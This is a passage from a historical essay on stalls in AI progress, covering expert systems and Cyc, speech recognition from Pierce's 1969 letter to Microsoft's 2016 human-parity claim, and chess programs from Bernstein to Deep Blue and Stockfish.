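Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that R1 was saving DEC $40 million a year by 1986. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the saving at $25 million, and says R1 had processed 80,000 orders by then with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. The larger figure may include savings from a related system, since DEC's own claim of over $40 million covered both. Other companies followed, including the chemical company DuPont, which had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and estimated its savings at $10 million a year. Spending on AI products rose from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

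In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, which was to produce a new kind of computer with hundreds of processors that would draw logical conclusions in parallel. The organisers' *Aim of the Project* described "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the core of future information processing. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

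Feigenbaum campaigned for an American answer, "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), and DARPA began its Strategic Computing program. Britain, which had cut AI funding after the Lighthill report, restored it through Alvey, a five-year computing research programme worth about £350 million. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Strategic Computing rested on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use as soon as the hardware improved.

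### The bust

Expert systems turned out to need constant maintenance. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year as DEC brought out new products. DEC's engineers had needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the program themselves. According to Polit, DEC then set up a fourteen-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

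Even at $100,000 each, those people would have cost about $6 million a year, so XCON was probably still a bargain. But few companies had such an expensive problem to solve. Firms that had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts had to hire AI specialists to maintain them, and these specialists were well paid and even scarcer. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which came out of university and industrial laboratories at about the same time. Relational databases became standard in every large company, while the market for expert system software collapsed.

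The government projects also disappointed their sponsors. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance numerical computing. In Japan, engineers built five models of the planned inference machine, one with 512 processors, but hardly anyone wanted them. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes the system as the world's fastest of its kind. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reprints a June 1992 *New York Times* story reporting that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government was offering its software free to anyone, even foreigners. The story also credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, judged the project more kindly,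 but he valued its planning most.

No AI researcher won a Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, from 1995 to 2010, during the long slump that Haigh calls the real AI winter. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in print less than a third as often as at its 1980s peak.

Lack of money doesn't explain this stall, because companies and three governments had funded the work generously. Lack of computing power doesn't explain it well either. Moravec's complaint that AI programs never got more than 1 MIPS applies less to programs with a few thousand rules, which ran well enough on ordinary machines. Japan even built computers specially for logical inference, but its programs didn't become much more intelligent.

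### Old techniques and missing fundamentals

Some researchers had doubted the method while sales were still rising. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems were largely based on twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper. They said significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

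They were right about the technique, and no refinement of it produced much more progress. They were less helpful about what to try instead. Backpropagation, the procedure that mattered most, reached a wide audience two years later, and it trained the many-layered networks that Minsky had once judged "sterile".

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and sharply cut its AI spending. He regarded expert systems as clever programming rather than progress toward intelligence. In an essay on the limits of AI from the mid-1980s, he argued that the field lacked fundamentals. Researchers had hoped to find a principle of self-organisation that would let a program arrange a mass of disordered information into a form it could use. They had not found one, so people had to do the arranging for every working program.

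Schwartz's verdict describes what expert systems lacked more exactly than any other. They could not arrange information for themselves, as a neural network trained on raw text does. A candidate for the principle behind this was already in print when Schwartz made his cuts, but nobody could tell how much it could do, because that depended on computers and data that did not exist yet. He was right that the programs DARPA was paying for lacked the fundamentals, but that does not mean nobody had found them.

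### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks blamed AI's stalled progress on the way programs represented the world. A typical robot of the time built an internal model of its surroundings, planned its movements inside the model and then tried to carry them out, so it spent far more time computing than moving. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), which Jordanous (2020) examines in detail, Brooks wrote that it was "better to use the world as its own model". His robots had layers of simple behaviour, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, that ran in parallel without central control. One of them, Herbert, collected drink cans around the MIT laboratory. It could cope with people walking about because it kept no map that their movements could make out of date.

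He also argued that evolution took about 3.5 billion years to develop movement and reaction, while people have been writing for only about 5,000. This suggested to him that language and logic were the easy part, and he thought researchers were spending far too much effort on them. Critics accused him of banning all representation. He answered that he rejected explicit goals and complete symbolic models of the world, but that a robot could still have partial models.

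A company that Brooks founded with his students sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners, so his approach was a practical success. The approach did not lead to reasoning or conversation, and ten years later Brooks was looking for an ingredient nobody had imagined. Language models learned to converse without first matching the abilities of insects. They do contain representations of the world, but learned ones. Brooks was therefore right about the representations he was attacking, but machines did not acquire abilities in the order he expected.

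### Winograd and Flores

Terry Winograd had written one of the most admired programs in AI, SHRDLU, for his 1971 thesis. It answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks and moved the blocks on request. It could also work out what the word "it" referred to and point out when a question was ambiguous. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue, and that the program was never robust, even in its own small world.

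In 1986 Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which concluded that computers cannot understand language. In one of their examples, someone asks if there is any water in the refrigerator, and another person answers yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to the first person, who is thirsty. No single definition of "water" would prevent such mistakes, because someone checking for damp would need a different one. Winograd and Flores held that words get their meaning from a background of shared concerns that nobody can spell out completely. A programmer therefore can't list in advance everything that matters, as Dreyfus had also argued.

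Their second argument was that saying something means taking on a commitment, such as answering for its truth or keeping a promise, and that a computer cannot do this. They recommended that researchers stop trying to make computers understand people and instead build tools to help people deal with one another.

The first argument was a good account of why SHRDLU and the expert systems failed, but it was wrong as a forecast about computers in general, because programs that learn from examples need no such list. Current language models handle the eggplant example without trouble. The second argument survives only because it never depended on performance. If understanding requires being answerable for one's words, then a machine that handled every conversation perfectly would still not understand, so neither the stall of the 1980s nor its end is evidence for or against the argument.

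### A stalled method and a stalled goal

Winograd and Flores had watched one method fail and concluded that the goal was out of reach. But a goal has stalled only when further work on every method people are trying has stopped producing better results, and even then somebody may find another method. In 1990 the evidence concerned hand-written rules. Companies still use such rules for narrow jobs, but the approach never recovered as a route to general ability, so people were right to give up on it for that purpose. The failure of this one method did not justify giving up on the goal as well.

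The bust had less to do with general intelligence than its reputation suggests, because hardly anyone had promised general intelligence. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about profitable programs for narrow tasks. A collection of forecasts he examined has only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three were extrapolations from computing power that had little to do with expert systems.

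When one method dominates a field, it is hard to separate the method's failure from the field's. Experts presumably back the approach they think most promising, so its failure is some reason for pessimism about the rest. That reason is weaker if the alternatives have not had a fair trial, and in the 1980s they had not. Rich's textbook dismissed learning programs that start with a random network in two sentences, because none had met "with any degree of success". The bust gave other methods more room. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a method for reasoning with networks of probabilities, and according to Communications of the ACM, both logicians and neural network researchers soon adopted a probabilistic approach.

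### Cyc

Unlike nearly everyone else, Douglas Lenat concluded that rules were the right method and that there were far too few of them. He thought an expert system failed outside its subject because it had none of the ordinary knowledge that people fall back on, so somebody should write that knowledge down. This was close to the "universal encyclopedia" that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. According to Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, which reposts a 2001 magazine article, Lenat estimated that the work would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and gave himself a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success.

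The project, Cyc, began at MCC in 1984 and moved to its own company, Cycorp, ten years later. Lenat's staff wrote down facts too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as "You have to be awake to eat", or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat 1995). To find more, they read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the wet head must belong to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then generalised each fact as broadly as they could ("animals have heads"), translated it into logic and checked it against what Cyc already contained.

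Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how Cyc uses such statements. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step. To answer whether that person is smiling, Cyc can combine the rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is an important achievement, that the achievements of people one loves make one happy, and that happy people smile. The answer is yes, and users can inspect the whole chain of reasoning.

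Speed was a constant problem. A general theorem prover could in principle have answered any question from these statements, but it ran into the combinatorial explosion, so Cyc's programmers added special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one type of problem. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat admitted in a footnote that the general prover had timed out on over a million queries in a row, and that about ten years earlier his team had "quietly" turned it off.

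By then Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the project's size at 30 million rules and its cost at $200 million. Haigh gives figures of 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but these probably describe MCC as a whole, since 400 people would have reached 2,000 person-years in five years and Cyc ran for four decades.

Lenat planned to stop adding knowledge to Cyc by hand once it contained enough to understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading. In 1990 he expected this by about 1995, and he later postponed the date more than once. In 2016 he described Cyc as essentially done, and a company began selling it more widely. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that, in work with financial firms, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing by inferring from an organisation chart that two people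 who had once sat next to each other must know each other. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among its other clients. These are respectable uses for a large expert system, but Cyc never began to learn on its own, and Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), Wolfram calls it "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself.

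### Whether language models prove Lenat right

Lenat argued that programs failed because they lacked common sense, and language models support him in one respect. Their everyday knowledge lets them handle cases that nobody foresaw, which expert systems could not do. But they learned that knowledge from text, which counts against his remedy of entering it by hand.

Lenat had a reason to think that text could not supply this knowledge. Writers leave out what every reader knows, so a program could read a whole library without finding the statement that barns have no heads. But text implies such facts without stating them, and his own staff were getting them out of ordinary sentences by working out what a reader had to know to make sense of them. Learning to predict words has a similar effect, because a model that has picked up the difference between horses and barns will make better predictions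 about sentences like the one above.

This makes it difficult to call Lenat's diagnosis vindicated. Cyc supplied far more knowledge than any earlier project, and the stall continued. Lenat had expected the turning point much earlier, though a defender could say that 30 million rules were still too few. The language models had a way to learn and the computing power to use it, which Cyc lacked. Schwartz's account fits that better than Lenat's does, but Lenat was right that AI needed far more knowledge than the few hundred rules some researchers had hoped would be enough.

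A month before he died, Lenat replied in his paper with Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of language models. They argued that these models produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct, and cannot trace an answer back to its sources. ChatGPT had answered that Romeo commits suicide, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave a wrong answer on whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. They wrote that Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each fact. They proposed combining the two, so that logic could catch a model's fabrications and the model could flag logical conclusions that match nothing people have written.

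Newer models answer such questions correctly, but the complaint behind the examples still applies, since models still sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. Cyc also has a reliability problem. Its rules are only usually true, and Lenat and Marcus say that its arguments often run to a hundred steps. If each step were right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, all the steps in a hundred-step argument would be right only about 37 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus concede that long chains can go wrong, which is one reason they wanted a language model as a check.

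Part of their proposal has been achieved without Cyc. In mathematics, language models now write proofs that a separate program verifies line by line. This works because mathematical rules have no exceptions, whereas nearly every statement in Cyc has some.

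## Speech recognition, 1969 to 2016

Speech recognition, the conversion of recorded speech into written words, stalled twice. Both times, some people concluded that a machine would have to understand language before it could transcribe speech. Progress is easier to judge in speech recognition than in expert systems, because researchers have scored their programs the same way for decades.

The usual score is the word error rate. Researchers compare the program's text with a careful human transcript, count the words that the program replaced, left out or added, and divide the total by the number of words in the transcript. Suppose someone says "please call me back before ten" and the program prints "please call back before the tent". It has left out "me", added "the" and replaced "ten", which makes three errors in six words, or 50 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent. A program that prints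 "wreck a nice beach" for "recognize speech" replaces two words and adds two, so it scores 200 per cent. Every word counts equally, so leaving out "not" raises the rate no more than leaving out "the".

### Pierce's letter

In 1952 Bell Telephone Laboratories built Audrey, a machine that recognised single digits. It worked for one trained speaker, according to *Speech Recognition* (2021), a set of slides from the engineering society IEEE. By 1969 programs could recognise small vocabularies from a few speakers with about 95 per cent accuracy, and John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired ALPAC, saw no economic use for them. He said so in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*.

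Pierce argued that people recognise speech by guessing what the speaker said from a general sense of what the conversation is about, rather than sound by sound or even word by word. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui 2015), a retrospective named after Pierce's letter, retells his example of a noisy train, where a native speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Both receive the same sound, so the native speaker must be drawing on a better knowledge of the language. Pierce concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter", which would type whatever anyone said to it, was "simply impossible" unless it had intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. He left open whether more limited uses might be worthwhile.

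Pierce thought most of the researchers behaved like "mad inventors" or "untrustworthy engineers". He mentioned speech recognition alongside turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer and going to the moon. A commenter on Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010) pointed out that he wrote this in the year of the first moon landing. Bell Labs stopped its own speech recognition research. Vitno's *A Brief History of ASR* reports that funding returned only after Pierce left in 1971, and Furui credits the restart to Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

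John McCarthy drafted a reply in November 1969. He agreed that speakers often leave out sounds, and that transcribing their speech into standard English often requires understanding it. But he argued that nobody yet knew how much English a program could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone, and that a program that took spoken commands could rule out any that made no sense. Raj Reddy already had a program that recognised 100 words in real time, with 95 per cent accuracy, on a PDP-10. McCarthy admitted that this was not good enough. He thought speech might become useful for limited jobs, such as giving commands to a shared computer, given a machine ten times faster, a screen showing what the program had recognised, and a few more years of work on the programs. Moravec remembered McCarthy as believing that existing computers were sufficient for AI, but in this draft McCarthy was counting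 on a faster one for speech.

### Harpy and the statistical method

McCarthy's limited forecast did well. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell recommended that speech programs use many more kinds of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning, and DARPA began a five-year programme. Sonix's *Automatic speech recognition* gives the programme's target as connected speech from several speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and less than 10 per cent error. By 1976 Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University had met the target with Harpy, which knew 1,011 words and got 91 per cent of sentences right. Harpy's task was easier than its vocabulary suggests, because its grammar allowed only a few dozen words at any point in a sentence. Harpy was also slow, taking about 28 million instructions to process each second of speech, or nearly half a minute on a 1-MIPS computer.

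Reddy writes in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, with two co-authors, that people in the early 1970s thought using the higher levels of knowledge might require significant breakthroughs in AI. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay system had a separate module for each kind of knowledge. Its later Harpy system put all of it into one network of possible sentences and searched for the path that best fitted the sound. Dragon, also from Carnegie Mellon, used a single statistical model for all the levels.

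Fred Jelinek's group at IBM also used statistics, with the formula their colleagues later applied to translation. The language model served the same purpose in both tasks. Instead of a translation model, speech recognition used an acoustic model, which gave the probability that someone saying certain words would produce the recorded sound.

The acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which treats each word as a chain of states, roughly one for each part of each sound. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only measurements of the sound, typically a hundred a second. At each step the model either stays in the same state or moves to the next, and each state makes some measurements more likely than others. If someone drawls "ten", the model stays longer in the states for the vowel. The program learns the probabilities of these moves and measurements from transcribed recordings,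 so nobody has to describe what a vowel sounds like.

Linguists objected that no human language works like this, and AI researchers doubted that such a simple model could represent grammar or meaning. Jelinek himself called the usual language models, which predict each word from the one or two before it, "moronic", but he thought it was hard to do provably better. He also famously remarked that his system improved "every time I fire a linguist". Bill Benzon, who had read the DARPA programme's technical reports as they came out, wrote in a comment on Jelinek's Language Log obituary that "it shouldn't have been possible" to get such results with those methods.

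A later experiment indicates how much of the guessing Pierce described can be done by a crude language model. Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen ran one recogniser on *Wall Street Journal* sentences limited to the 5,000 most common words, changing only its language model. Language Log published the results in *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*.

| What the language model used | Word error rate |
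|---|---|
| Nothing, with all 5,000 words equally likely | 69.2% |
| How common each word is | 32.8% |
| The previous word | 7.4% |
| The previous two words | 5.1% |

Pierce was right that sound alone is not enough, since the program got most words wrong without a language model. But adding information about which words tend to follow which removed nearly all of those errors, and the program did not need to understand the news. Newspaper sentences are more predictable than conversation, so the experiment does not show how far this method could go.

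After the 1970s, speech recognition mostly had to wait for better computers and more data. James Baker, who had built Dragon, spent fifteen years developing a dictation program for ordinary computers, which his company released in 1997 as Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Reddy and his colleagues, including Baker, write that its success did not come from radically new algorithms. The company aimed for recognition that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. Ending the first stall therefore took a change of method, which came within a few years of Pierce's letter, and then two decades of cheaper computing and larger collections of speech and text.

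### The plateau of the 2000s

Conversation is harder than dictation, because people mumble, interrupt and correct themselves. American funding for speech research resumed in the mid-1980s, organised around shared tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later ran official tests on recorded telephone calls. Cambridge University had the best single system in the March 2000 results (NIST 2000). Its word error rate on 42,993 words was 25.4 per cent, made up of 15.2 per cent replaced, 7.7 per cent left out and 2.5 per cent added. Combining the output of several systems lowered this only to 25.1 per cent. Two years later, on new recordings, Cambridge won again with 23.9 per cent.

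Fortner (2010) declared speech recognition dead in *Rest in Peas*. He wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80 per cent, while people can reach 98 per cent, and that "adding data or computing power made no difference". The text available for language models had grown from a million words in the 1980s to a trillion by 2006, but he reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had checked accuracy that year and found no change.

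Fortner thought the problem was fundamental. He argued that speech does not carry enough information to be interpreted reliably, even with statistics from enormous amounts of text. A program that always chooses the most likely words will tend to replace the rare ones that carry the meaning. Attempts to add grammar and meaning had also fallen short. Microsoft's MindNet, which traced links between dictionary definitions, could infer that the driver in "The driver struck the ball" was a golf club, but Microsoft shelved it in 2005.

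People had expected speech recognition to lead to intelligent machines, but now it seemed to need them first. "We have neither the chicken nor the egg," he wrote. He thought the expectation that AI would arrive soon had leveled off along with speech recognition accuracy.

People in the industry replied that Fortner had the wrong figures. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which by then owned Dragon's software, commented that an accuracy figure means nothing unless one names the task, and that dictation did far better than a 20 per cent error rate. *Rest in Peas* (kmaclean, 2010), a forum post named after Fortner's essay, reproduces Foley's comment. Fortner had also put the accuracy of parsers, programs that analyse grammar, at 80 per cent. A commenter at Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* reported that language researchers put it at 88 to 95 per cent.

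Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, objected to the standard. In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, he compared Fortner to someone who pronounces aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot reach the moon. He described speech recognition as an imperfect tool that people already used to check flights and manage bank accounts. He said that after the attacks of September 2001, DARPA had moved its money to a project that interpreted speech and text in several languages, mostly for security. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* criticized Fortner for overlooking voice search on mobile phones.

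These replies mostly defended easier tasks, and Foley conceded that other technologies were "still tackling" conversation. The official tests were a better answer. The best system in the 2003 test had an error rate of 20.4 per cent. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that IBM got 16.1 per cent on the same recordings a year later. Prasad and colleagues, who built a joint system for the American company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI, cut their error rate by nearly 23 per cent that year on another set of calls. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* also lists a test of telephone calls in October 2004, although Fortner believed that NIST had last tested conversation in 2002.

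Accuracy therefore did not flatten in 2001. If there was a stall, it began around 2004, when DARPA's programme on telephone speech ended and NIST turned to recordings of meetings. The task then had less funding and no regular test, so it is hard to tell a lack of progress from a lack of effort and measurement. Fortner was right, though, that machines were still far behind people at transcribing conversation in 2010.

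### Deep networks

The systems of the 2000s used hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, which are sets of overlapping bell curves that describe which sound measurements a state tends to produce. In 2011 three Microsoft researchers replaced the mixtures with a deep neural network and kept the rest of the system. The network took eleven successive measurements and estimated how probable each state was. Methods for training many layers had recently become available, along with graphics processors fast enough to run them.

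Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reported that deep neural networks reduced the error rate on part of the 2003 telephone test from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. The systems with and without the networks learned from the same 309 hours of speech. An older type of system needed 2,000 hours, adjustment to each speaker and several passes over the recording to reach 18.6 per cent.

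Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, list the steps in between:

| Acoustic model, trained on 309 hours | Adjustable numbers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| The same, with five neighbouring measurements on each side | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
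| Network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| The same, after two refinements | 15.2 million | 18.5% |

A network with one hidden layer performed worse than the older method, Gaussian mixtures, until it also received the neighbouring measurements, which made it slightly better. The largest gain came from arranging the same number of weights in seven layers. Researchers had tried networks with one hidden layer around 1990 and found too little benefit to give up Gaussian mixtures. This evidence suggests that the benefit was small because they could train only shallow networks.

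Hinton and colleagues, who came from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, found improvements on four other tasks. The error rate fell by 23 per cent on Google's voice input for phones, to 12.3 per cent, even though the older system had been trained on more speech. On YouTube videos it fell from 52.3 to 47.6 per cent, and on broadcast news only from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent. Pieraccini had predicted that "some smart kid from a university" would find a better recipe, and two of Hinton's co-authors had been his graduate students. Their networks had been doing well since 2009 on a small test of read sentences, so the method that ended the stall already existed when Fortner wrote.

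### Why more data began to help again

By then more training data brought little improvement, though Fortner's claim that it made no difference was too strong. IBM's 2004 system learned from 2,100 hours of speech, about ten times as much as before, and its error rate was 21 per cent lower than the previous year's best. In a separate comparison, one new training technique reduced the error rate by almost 7 per cent. If it helped as much in the full system, the extra data and all the other improvements together reduced the rate by only about 15 per cent.

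The reason is that a mixture uses its examples less efficiently than a network does. Suppose a vowel varies with the speaker's voice, the speed of talking and the background noise, and each of these factors has ten levels. That makes 1,000 combinations. A mixture treats every measurement as coming from a single bell curve, so it needs roughly one curve for each combination, and each curve is fitted to a thousandth of the recordings. A network can describe one measurement with several units at once. It could use ten units for each factor, and each of these 30 units would learn from a tenth of the recordings. If the recordings also varied by a fourth factor with ten levels, the mixture would need 10,000 curves and ten times as much speech to fit them, while the network would need ten more units.

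Hinton and colleagues make the same point with a sphere. A few numbers can describe its surface, but covering it with simple bell curves takes a very large number of curves. The researchers expected speech to be similar, because a small number of movements in the mouth and throat produce the hundreds of measurements a recogniser receives. One of IBM's 2004 models had 849,000 bell curves.

More text had also stopped helping much. In a comment on the Language Log post about Lee and Chen's experiment, Ciprian Chelba described a language model for voice search built from 250 billion words. That text already contained 97 per cent of the three-word sequences in the test, so more text could have added few new ones. The error rate was still 15 to 17 per cent, largely because of the acoustic model, which more text could not improve.

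Networks gained more from additional speech. On a Microsoft voice search task, doubling the training speech from 24 to 48 hours raised the share of sentences that the network got entirely right from 69.6 to 71.7 per cent. When the extra recordings had no transcripts, the share rose only to 69.8 per cent. Developers kept adding speech for years, and OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours.

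When extra data does not help, either there is nothing more to learn from the data or the model cannot learn it. An accuracy curve looks the same in both cases. The flat curve was evidence about Gaussian mixtures and word counts, though Fortner took it as evidence about speech itself. Seide and colleagues ended the stall with the same 309 hours, so lack of data did not cause it either. They needed a different model and computers fast enough to train it, and more data became worth collecting only after they had both.

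### The claim of human parity

Furui joined NTT in 1970. Twenty years later, when someone asked him how long human-level speech recognition would take, he asked for another twenty years. In 2015 he wrote that it was still nowhere near human level. In October 2016 a Microsoft group announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that its system had slightly outperformed professional transcribers on the telephone calls that NIST had used in March 2000.

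| | Calls between strangers | Calls between friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |

The best system of 2000 had a word error rate of 25.4 per cent on the two test sets together. The Microsoft group credited its 2016 result to careful engineering of networks whose basic structures researchers had long known, so the result used no new principle beyond those behind the results of 2011 and 2012.

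The comparison with people was less secure. A tenth of a percentage point on the first set, calls between strangers, is only about twenty words. In 2017 IBM hired other transcribers, had a second person check their work, and measured human error at 5.1 per cent on the first set and 6.8 per cent on the second, calls between friends and family. By that standard Microsoft's system was slightly worse than people on the first set and much worse on the second. Most of the speakers in the first set also appear in the usual training recordings, which gives a program an advantage it would not have with a new caller. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial systems on real conversations and found much higher error rates than the best published ones.

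Accuracy still depends heavily on the recording. In mid-2025 Nvidia's Canary-Qwen led Hugging Face's public ranking of speech recognisers, with an average error rate of 5.6 per cent over eight English test sets. Its error rate ranged from 1.6 per cent on clearly read audiobooks to about 10 per cent on meetings. By 2026 people routinely talked to AI models instead of typing, but overlapping voices, heavy noise and languages with few recordings still caused more mistakes.

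Pierce's phonetic typewriter therefore exists for most everyday purposes. He was wrong that it would need a native speaker's intelligence, because the system of 2016 could transcribe a telephone call about as well as many professionals but could not have answered a question about the call. Canary-Qwen includes a small language model, so developers have found a use for the knowledge of language that Pierce had in mind, but they added it after recognisers had come close to human accuracy without it.

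## Chess and Go, 1958 to 2016

Game-playing programs are even easier to compare than speech recognisers, because every game has a result. Chess and Go players measure strength with the Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their games, counting a draw as half a win. That is 76 per cent for a 200-point lead and 91 per cent for a 400-point lead. Garry Kasparov's chess rating peaked at 2,851, while an ordinary club player has about 1,500. Researchers can also measure the effect of faster machines by running one program at two speeds, and the effect of better programs by running two programs at the same speed.

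### From five positions a second to 200 million

A chess program looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best outcome against best play. The scoring formula counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. An average position has about 35 legal moves, so the search runs into the combinatorial explosion. By the early 1960s, programmers had a method called alpha-beta pruning that reduces the number of positions a program must examine. If the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then sees that a second move would lose a rook to one reply, it can drop the second move without examining any other replies. At best, this lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

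The first program to play full games of chess, which Alex Bernstein wrote at IBM in 1957, considered seven moves at each of four steps. The computer took about eight minutes to examine the resulting 2,401 positions.

| Year | Machine | Positions per second | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program, on an IBM 704 | About 5 | Novice |
| Early 1980s | Belle, from Bell Labs | About 160,000 | Master, about 2,300 |
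| 1988 | Deep Thought, from Carnegie Mellon | About 700,000 | Beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, from IBM | 200 million | Beat Kasparov in a match |

Chess programs kept improving through the decades when, by Moravec's account, most AI programs ran on only 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec attributes this to the prestige of chess, which attracted the resources of large computer companies and engineers willing to design special machines. Deep Blue had 480 chess-only chips, and he estimates that an ordinary computer would have needed three million MIPS to do their work. He rates the best programs at about 800 in 1956 and over 2,700 in 1997. He credits the improvement to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. John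 McCarthy, in *AI as Sport* (1997), called Deep Blue's victory the culmination of "a 22-year engineering effort".

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by a single point over six games, which did not prove that it was the stronger player. Chess programs overtook the best human players in ratings in 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress.

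In the late 1970s, Belle's builders had tested the effect of speed by having it play twenty-game matches against a copy of itself that looked one fewer move ahead. Looking four moves ahead instead of three won 16 points out of 20, and looking five ahead instead of four won 14½. They concluded that each doubling of speed was worth about 100 rating points, although the gain shrank above a rating of 2,000. One of them estimated in the early 1980s that a machine looking 12 or 13 moves ahead could compete for the world title, and Deep Blue later typically looked about 12 ahead.

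About 25 doublings separate Bernstein's program from Deep Blue. At 100 points each, they would add about 2,500 points. Moravec reports a rise of 1,900, which is consistent with the gain per doubling shrinking over time.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared 31 programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a rating increase of 242 points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. The second figure overstates the effect of computing power, because programming also improved year after year and the calculation did not include it separately.

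### New programs on old machines

One way to separate the two causes is to slow down a recent program. Hippke (2020) did this in *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, using Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016 that used no neural network. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written a good enough program.

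Hippke ran 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate slower machines, Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then used old speed tests to match each limit to a figure in MIPS and a year. On a 2019 computer, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell below 3,000 at a few thousand MIPS and reached Kasparov's 2,850 at 68 MIPS. Intel's 486-DX4, an ordinary desktop processor released in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. A home computer running Stockfish could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him.

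Hippke estimates that the newer software's advantage over the best desktop programs of the time equaled about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. By Moravec's estimate, Deep Blue's chips provided the equivalent of three million MIPS, about 44,000 times what Stockfish needed. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed those chips, wrote in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) that a redesigned chip examining 30 million positions a second might bring champion-level chess to a desktop computer, but better programs made such a chip unnecessary.

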